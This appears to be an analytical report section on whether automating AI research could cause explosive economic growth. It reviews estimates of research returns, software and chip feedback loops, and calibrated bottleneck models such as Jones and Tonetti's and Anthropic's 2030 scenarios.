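In 2021, Davidson estimated a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would be developed in time for explosive growth this century, and a more than one-third chance that such AI would then cause it. Multiplying the two gives his headline figure of more than 10%. This is a minimum, so it is compatible with the overall chance of about 30% that he gives elsewhere in the report. Recent progress has made his estimate of when AI would arrive the most outdated part of the forecast. His estimate of what AI would do to growth depends on the models and objections above.

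Davidson also sees about a 25% chance that income per person at the frontier keeps growing by roughly 2% a year until 2100, even if population growth slows. The evidence is 150 years of steady growth, a shorter but much better measured record than that of world output. He also cites a survey in which every economist thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. However, the survey showed them growth rates only for the 20th century and did not mention AI.

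Steady economic growth is hard to explain because it usually requires special parameter values, as in Roodman's model. Davidson allows that some unknown mechanism may maintain it, but he thinks that without a major advance in AI, economic growth is more likely to slow as population growth slows.

Davidson found one objection based on current data partly convincing. If explosive growth were close, some large part of the economy should already be growing very fast, as British manufacturing did before the Industrial Revolution showed up in national output. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in American productivity, wages and investment. He found no movement towards explosive growth in five of his seven tests, and in the other two the movement was so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. His data ran only to about 2014. Davidson took the results as a reason to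 doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not to rule it out later in the century.

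## Measured returns to research effort

The software feedback loop accelerates only if the returns to research, r, are above 1, while a fully automated economy can accelerate with a much lower value. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they estimate it from history by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

### From growth rates to r

When a technology improves at a steady percentage rate, its growth rate is λ/β times that of research input, as in semi-endogenous growth theory. Rearranging gives:

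r = λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of S)

The two growth rates give r without separating λ from β. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the usual argument applying this to AI, which is that if algorithms have improved faster than research input has grown, progress should speed up once AI does all the research.

The standard estimates outside AI come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the amount of research effort. In the United States, research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by 5.1% a year. Technology improved by about 1.65% a year, so research productivity fell by about 3.1% (5.1/1.65)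 for each 1% improvement in technology. If λ is 1, then β is about 3.1 and r is 1/3.1, or 0.32.

Dividing the growth rates directly gives 1.65/4.3, or 0.38. The two answers differ because growth slowed over the period, so the economy was not quite on the steady path that the formula assumes. The difference hardly matters for the whole economy, but one this large could change the conclusion for AI software, where most estimates are close to 1.

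### Chips, crops and medicines

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014, or about once every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on chips rose 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. Chip research got much harder, since the last doubling took 18 times as many researchers as the first, but r was still high because the technology improved much faster than research effort grew.

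Farming is at the other extreme. By their narrower measure, research on corn seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. Their β for corn is 7.2, which gives an r of 0.14.

In medicine, research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, and the number of new drugs per unit of research fell about fivefold. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites a longer series in which a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. These figures show that drug research has become harder, but they don't give a comparable r, because a count of new drugs doesn't measure how much better medicine has become.

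The American figure of 0.32 therefore averages over very different fields, and it says little about the returns in AI software.

### Estimates for AI software

Software could plausibly have higher returns than the rest of the economy. A better algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, needs no new factory, and can often be tested in hours rather than over a growing season or a clinical trial. The field is also young, so it may have more easy discoveries left. But researchers have already made some of the easy discoveries, and those gains can't be repeated. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

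In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) made an influential early estimate of the returns to AI research effort. They compared how quickly efficiency doubled in several areas of AI with the growth of research input, and found returns of between 1 and 4. A program is more efficient if it needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance. Tadepalli points out that their figures measure the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can support depends on the efficiency of running a trained model, which may improve at a different rate.

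Later estimates are mostly lower. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found a good chance that r is above 1 but could not rule out a value below 1. They call the data on research input and output very imperfect. The table includes the other estimates Tadepalli compares and shows which loop each bears on.

| Technology | Estimated by | r | Range | Feedback loop |
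|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | – | Whole economy |
| Corn yields | Bloom and colleagues | 0.14 | – | One part of the whole economy |
| Transistors per chip | Bloom and colleagues | about 5 | – | AI designing better chips |
| Chess programs | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Software |
| Image recognition | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Software |
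| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Software |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Software |
| Several areas of AI | Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Software |
| Running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Software |

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed it.

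The spread between estimates comes largely from disagreement about the efficiency of AI software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how fast it improves, and assume that research input triples every year. Dividing the growth rates gives these values of r:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
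| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Initial training, language models in general | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, newer estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Estimates of r also depend on how research input is measured. Tadepalli uses the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and divides an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year by that growth to get an r of 1.07. Using Cunningham and colleagues' threefold growth, which also reflects the growing supply of chips for experiments, would lower his r to 0.84. The evidence shows that returns to AI software research are probably well above those of the whole economy, but not whether they are above or below 1.

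All of these estimates also come from periods when the workforce grew gradually. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. Such a large and sudden increase could produce much more duplicated work than the historical λ implies.

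### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. In the past, companies added staff and chips together, so the historical r reflects growth in both. In the software loop, the stock of chips is fixed and only research labour grows.

Suppose research input is labour^θ × computing^(1−θ), where θ is labour's share of research spending. Doubling labour alone multiplies research input by 2^θ, so the loop accelerates only if r × θ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If θ is one-third, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than every central estimate for software in the table. If θ is one-half, r would have to exceed 2.

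The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between labour and computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the actual degree from how AI companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed. According to Tadepalli, estimates range from easy substitution to none, where each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

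If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data imply that a software-only explosion is impossible, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. But they argue that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. More efficient algorithms might also let the same chips run more experiments. However, experiments already use most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments.

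There is a related doubt about whether better algorithms work without more chips. The efficiency figures above show faster progress for large models than for small ones, so some of the gains may have depended on the growth in computing power. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, with T as training computing power:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, improving the algorithms achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. They counter that companies may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the chips they had.

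Better data could narrow this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Feedback between research sectors

Growth could still accelerate with an r below 1 in software if progress in software also sped up research elsewhere. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a network of research sectors. In the model, better technology in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes super-exponential if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

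The two-sector case is easy to work out. Let A be the efficiency of software and Q the quality of chips, and suppose that new designs immediately replace old chips at no extra cost. The amount of AI research labour is then proportional to Q × A, and both sectors use it:

growth rate of A = constant × (Q·A)^λ × A^(−β₁)

growth rate of Q = constant × (Q·A)^λ × Q^(−β₂)

Over time, the growth rates of the two technologies settle into the same ratio as their returns, λ/β₁ and λ/β₂. Growth accelerates if these returns add up to more than 1. With returns of 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips, progress in either alone would slow down, but progress in both together would accelerate.

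For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues' condition uses a table of how strongly each accumulable input speeds up the growth of every other. Cunningham and colleagues explain that progress accelerates when the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, which they call simple, calibrated to recent trends in AI. In it, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite output within six years. The date is less useful than the general result that growth can accelerate even at the lower estimates of r for software, if AI also improves chips or raises the income that pays for research.

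Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough estimates of the chance that each loop alone would keep progress accelerating: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology, and 80% for chip production. The r of 5 for chip technology describes the decades up to 2014, so it doesn't necessarily justify a chance above 65%. Future returns could be much lower because, as Thorstad notes, the transistors in the best chips are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

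### How much better AI has to speed up research

Using r on its own assumes that AI already does all the research. Before then, better AI raises research effort only as far as it helps the people who still do some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues include this step in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which means that progress in AI speeds up even if the supply of people and chips stays fixed. They write λ and 1 − β as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the notation used here, the condition is:

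r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

If AI did all the research and doubling efficiency doubled research effort, the last two terms would multiply to 1, leaving the usual condition that r exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI models. In past data, doubling efficiency or training computing power was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. They set r at 1, so a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort for progress to accelerate, which is about 15% more effort per point.

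To see how close AI was to this threshold, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%.

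The calculation suggests that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but this result depends on setting r at 1. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would be about 8% a point, below the estimated 9%. But 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the staff's estimate very likely exaggerated, and staff are only one input to research. If salaries are a third of the cost, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

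An average since early 2025 could also be out of date, because more capable models may add more to research with each point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the response has risen, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Even if AI crossed the threshold, the acceleration could be temporary, because AI may be better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose a model needs two processes, and AI reduces the compute used by only one of them. Total efficiency rises quickly until the other process uses nearly all of the compute, and then barely improves. The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get rapidly better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at the work that produces most economic output.

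### More researchers or better ones

Most estimates of r treat better AI as a larger workforce of identical researchers. Ord calls runaway growth from such a workforce an efficiency explosion, and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which the researchers themselves become smarter. His paper defines r as 1 + λ − β, whereas this report defines it as λ/β. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, his r is −1 and the r used here is one-third. Both definitions give the same threshold for runaway growth, because r is above 1 under either one exactly when λ is greater than β.

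Ord argues that counting only efficiency gives a kind of lower limit on what AI could do, because AI systems could also use their research time to make themselves more intelligent. The best plan would presumably combine the two. Tadepalli makes a related objection to the usual models, which imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

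But Tadepalli's own model makes an explosion harder to achieve. It divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do at first. Better AI has two effects, which he measures separately. It does more work per chip on the tasks it can already do, and it becomes able to do more of the tasks. An explosion requires both to happen fast enough:

r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

When technology improves by 1%, work per chip rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and is 0 if it can't at all. If technology is measured by efficiency, η is 1 and r_E is the familiar r.

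If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, it only spreads the same computing power more thinly. Efficiency gains alone are not enough either, because the tasks left to people eventually limit progress. Ord's lower limit therefore holds only if AI can already do all the research, which the models he discusses assume from the start.

Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over tasks from measurements by the evaluator METR. METR's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

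With σ at 0.61, these figures make r_C 3.45, well above the threshold. Even if no task could make up for another, r_C would be about 1.35. But the calculation assumes that METR's 96 tasks represent AI research as a whole. Ord warns that a model's time horizon could become infinite once it was perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. The estimate for new abilities may therefore be too optimistic.

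To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs:

| Result | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Efficiency improves too slowly | 37% |
| New abilities arrive too slowly | 7% |
| Both too slow | 7% |

He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, nearly twice as much as learning all the other inputs together.

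### Whether diminishing returns rule out an explosion

Thorstad argues that diminishing returns make a sustained explosion in machine intelligence very unlikely. He is responding to the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad thinks claims this strong need equally strong evidence. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement, and that using AI researchers would not help because the problems get harder whoever works on them.

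That last point is right, but any model with a β above 0 already allows for it. Thorstad uses the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research as a leading example of diminishing returns, yet the same data give an r of about 5. His argument holds only if r falls below 1 and stays there, which falling productivity alone does not show.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in players' Elo ratings, and the pattern is similar in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. Ord responds to such comparisons by pointing out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. The strength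 of a feedback loop depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next round of research, which Cunningham and colleagues try to measure directly.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Tadepalli's model is a partial answer, since the part that resists automation can keep shrinking. At his central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research input divides that part by about 2.5, so one doubling would raise the maximum speedup from 10 times to about 25. This works only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks at that rate, including those that are hard for reasons other than their length.

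The philosopher David Chalmers defended the possibility of an explosion by proposing that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately better designs. He cited the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could design. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

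Ord reaches a similar conclusion about measurement, though he takes the possibility of an explosion much more seriously. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on returns at every future level of technology, and these could rise or fall outside the measured range. An r above 1 today is some evidence that progress would accelerate, and an r below 1 is some evidence against it. Ord also recommends tracking how returns change over time and how much AI companies can shorten the time it takes to develop each new model.

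## Calibrated models of bottlenecks in an automated economy

Even if AI research speeds itself up, the wider economy could still grow slowly, because output also depends on work that better software doesn't do. Economists have begun to estimate how much these bottlenecks would slow growth. They calibrate a model, which means choosing its parameters to match past data, and then simulate the coming decades. Their simulated growth rates for the United States range from 2.5% a year in 2075 to 15% a year in 2030.

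### What an unlimited supply of one task is worth

The main models use the same kind of equation for output:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task performed. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, because total output cannot exceed the amount of the scarcest task.

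The equation is simplest when σ is one-half, since both exponents are then −1:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

With two tasks and 10 units of each, output is 5. An unlimited supply of the first task makes 1/Y₁ zero, but output rises only to 10.

In a competitive market, each task's share of GDP equals its share of the sum on the right. Tasks worth a share s of GDP therefore contribute s/Y to the sum. An unlimited supply of them removes that part and leaves (1−s)/Y, so:

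new output = old output × 1/(1−s)

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. For a GDP share s and any elasticity σ below 1, the factor is (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows this factor for different values.

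| Share of GDP in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third (half of all labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One-half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The choice of σ makes little difference for software but a large one once AI can do most work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces cognitive labour worth half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19%, which matches a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, the same change would double GDP.

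Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3 in their March 2026 draft. Studies of how easily machines can replace workers find elasticities of about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for σ because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

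The history of computers also suggests that σ is below 1. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers' share of American business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about computing so far, but AI could differ by taking over tasks that earlier computers could not do.

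The figures in the table also hold the amounts of all other tasks fixed, which understates the long-run gain. Suppose that cognitive workers, other workers and capital each earn a third of GDP, and that σ is one-half. Unlimited cognitive work then makes output 1.5 times as large. If the cognitive workers move to the other jobs and do them as well as the people already there, output doubles from its starting level. If investors then add capital until its return is back to normal, output reaches a limit of four times its starting level.

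### Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines as soon as they cost the same as people, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

This gives an equation for productivity growth, the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain:

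productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline combines people's improvement with other sources of growth, such as better products. In American private business, productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital received 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1% a year. Machines must therefore have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry they studied, and 9.5 points in computers and electronics.

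They also calculate that if firms had never used machines for more tasks than they did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. The machines would have kept improving, but at tasks that made up a shrinking share of the economy's costs.

The weakest part of this analysis is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one by decade. Its answers put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true pace was half that, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti's January draft also put the gap higher, at 5 points or more. Machines plausibly improved much faster than people, but the figure of 3 points is very uncertain.

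### Their projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add the research equation with a λ of 1 and a β of 3, so that r is one-third. Research and investment each receive a fixed share of output (20% for investment), and the population grows by 1% a year. New ideas improve both people and machines, but machines much more. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

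The first scenario assumes that past patterns continue, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March draft, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Growth is slightly faster in the slides Jones presented in May, where income in 2060 is about 15% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

The second scenario is called "Moore's Law everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. All machines improve as fast relative to people as they have in the computer industry. The projections for this scenario rose considerably between March and May:

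| Year | Growth, March draft (% a year) | Growth, May slides (% a year) | Income compared with 2% growth, May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2 | 4.7 | the same |
| 2030 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 1.5 times |
| 2040 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 3.2 times |
| 2050 | – | – | 23.5 times |

The May figures imply average growth of more than 20% a year in the 2040s, so growth would probably pass 30% before 2050. In the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth more than twice the long-run American rate, so it is more useful for estimating how long an acceleration might take than when it would happen.

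Each scenario has three possible endings. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do the last 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the middle case, people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If past patterns continue, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth statistics which one the economy was on.

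For the middle case, Jones and Tonetti derive a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself:

feedback = r × (p + m × k/(1−k))

Here p and m are the percentages by which 1% more ideas improves people and machines, and k is capital's share of income, which settles at about 0.36. They set p at 0.5, and m at 4.1 in the first scenario and 10 in the second. The feedback is then 0.95 and 2.06. Growth explodes if it is above 1. Below 1, income growth eventually settles at:

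population growth × feedback/(1 − feedback)

A feedback of 0.95 and population growth of 1% give long-run growth of 19% a year, although the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate. A feedback of 0.90 would give 9%. If the population stopped growing, income growth would eventually fade to zero in both cases. Population growth can therefore determine long-run growth even in an economy where machines do nearly everything, if the feedback is just below 1.

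### Replies to the weak-link projections

How much do these projections depend on σ, and how much on the pace of automation? Jones and Tonetti give an approximate version of the feedback measure that includes both:

feedback ≈ (0.5 + x/(1−σ))/3

x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year at the start. With an x of 1.7 and a σ of 0.3, the feedback is about 1. Changing σ to 0.1 or 0.5 gives 0.8 or 1.3, which is enough to decide whether growth explodes. Raising x to 4, roughly the pace in the computer industry, gives 2.1. Both inputs matter, but the difference between the two scenarios comes entirely from how fast machines improve, and therefore from how fast they take over tasks.

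Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model includes little that is specific to AI. He was replying to the January draft, but his objections also apply to the later one. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold production back. This objection is serious because Jones himself says that weak links earn high returns. But the incentive doesn't make every task easy to automate. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 competition showed what they could do.

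Coey also objects that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI improving itself. Coey adds that AI might raise λ by helping researchers choose better experiments, or lower β by helping them find and combine earlier work. Either change would raise r, the returns to research, and strengthen the feedback. At the first scenario's values, raising r from 0.33 to 0.36 would push the feedback above 1. Estimates of r are much less precise than that, so the model gives only weak grounds for expecting steady rather than explosive growth in the distant future. Its prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is less sensitive to r, because the remaining human tasks still have to be automated.

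He also proposes treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment. They would help with the weak links only if they could do those tasks, so this proposal depends on AI's abilities as much as the original model does.

Physical tasks are the hardest part of that question. Jones and Tonetti think people may still be needed for several decades to calm a confused dementia patient at night, rewire a renovated building or run a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario. A later draft of their paper lowers σ, the elasticity between human and automated tasks, to 0.2. The post argues that σ stops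 mattering once people are no longer the weak link.

That conclusion follows if general-purpose robots arrive on his schedule, but his evidence for the schedule is weaker, because he applies the trend in METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks, to physical work. His stronger point is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they reflect little of the recent progress in AI. He also expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030. A low elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else would then matter for the same reason that it matters for labour now.

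### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Other models project what would happen if AI took over work much faster than past machines did. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, links computing power, algorithms and automation to the economy, and users can change its parameters in an online tool. Jones and Tonetti group Epoch AI's work with scenarios that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024. In both, growth could become explosive if AI automates the production of goods and ideas.

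*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), published for the AI company Anthropic, presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Jones also co-wrote the paper with Tonetti, so the large difference between the two papers' results does not reflect two schools of economists with opposite views of weak links.

In the model, AI can do only cognitive work, which employs 62% of American workers. Each scenario specifies how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. In the extreme scenario, AI can do tasks that made up half of all human work in 2024, and firms use it for 60% of those tasks, or 30% of all 2024 work. AI does nine-tenths of that 30% without a person, and productivity on the tasks it performs more than doubles.

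| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 2024's human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain on these tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| US GDP at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
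| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Economy-wide productivity is only 13% higher in the extreme scenario than it would be without AI. Much of the rest of the gain in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger. Without AI, capital would be worth about 3.5 times GDP, or $117 trillion, in 2030. The scenario therefore requires roughly $65 trillion of additional machines, chips and buildings, nearly all within three and a half years. That is about half of American output each year, on top of normal investment.

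Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that AI mainly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance from around the world and build in a year or two. Foreign money can pay for the equipment, but factories still have to produce it and power stations have to supply its electricity. This makes it hard to believe that the extreme scenario could happen by 2030, even if AI improves as fast as the scenario assumes.

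According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Which assumption makes the difference

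The table compares the two models. For Jones and Tonetti, it uses the March draft except for the 2040 growth rate, which comes from the May slides.

| Scenario | Automation | σ | Investment | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, continuing the past | Machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people | 0.3 | 20% of output | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, Moore's Law everywhere | Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people | 0.3 (0.2 in a later draft) | 20% of output | 13% in 2040 |
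| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI does 4% of human work by 2030 | 0.5 | Capital 2% above its path without AI | 2.4% in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI does 12% by 2030 | 0.5 | Capital 14% above | 5.4% in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does 30% by 2030 | 0.5 | Capital 56% above | 15.4% in 2030 |

The pace of automation explains most of the gap. σ is the same in all three of Anthropic's scenarios, yet growth ranges from 2.4% to 15.4%. In the extreme scenario, AI working alone takes over more than 8% of the remaining human work each year between mid-2026 and 2030. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the past rate was 1.7% a year in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry.

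The models also differ in how much automating a task saves at first. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the machine is initially no cheaper than the worker, and the savings build up over decades. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does the task in 2030 for less than half what a worker would have cost, before allowing for changes in wages and the price of capital, so rapid automation produces a large gain immediately. The gain also depends on investors supplying the extra capital, because a shortage would raise the price of capital and reduce output growth.

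### A surge or a lasting acceleration

The 15% growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario comes from a rapid, one-time shift of cognitive work to AI. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model leaves out advances in robotics. If their adoption curves continued, AI would be doing about 91% of cognitive work by 2033 and 98% by 2035. Further adoption could then add little to growth. Cheaper AI would still help, but physical work would increasingly limit output. The economy would end up much larger, but growth would fall back towards its earlier rate.

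Research doesn't change this outcome in the model. A 32% larger economy spends more on research, but because β is about 3, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. If the higher spending continued, the stock would eventually be about 10% larger. Better ideas also don't lead to further automation, because each scenario fixes its pace in advance. Korinek and colleagues say that the model therefore can't produce a singularity and probably gives a lower bound on AI's effect on innovation.

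Jones and Tonetti's model does include that feedback, so its growth rate can keep rising. But Jones concludes that AI must first remove the vast majority of weak links, which delays the largest gains. Lasting super-exponential growth would therefore require machines that can do nearly all physical work too.

A burst of adoption and the start of a lasting acceleration could look the same in GDP statistics for several years. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are increasing. Those measurements could help distinguish Anthropic's three scenarios. To tell whether fast growth would last, economists would also need to see whether robots were taking over physical tasks, and whether growth kept rising after AI was doing most cognitive work.

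## Economic statistics, AI research records and forecasts in 2026

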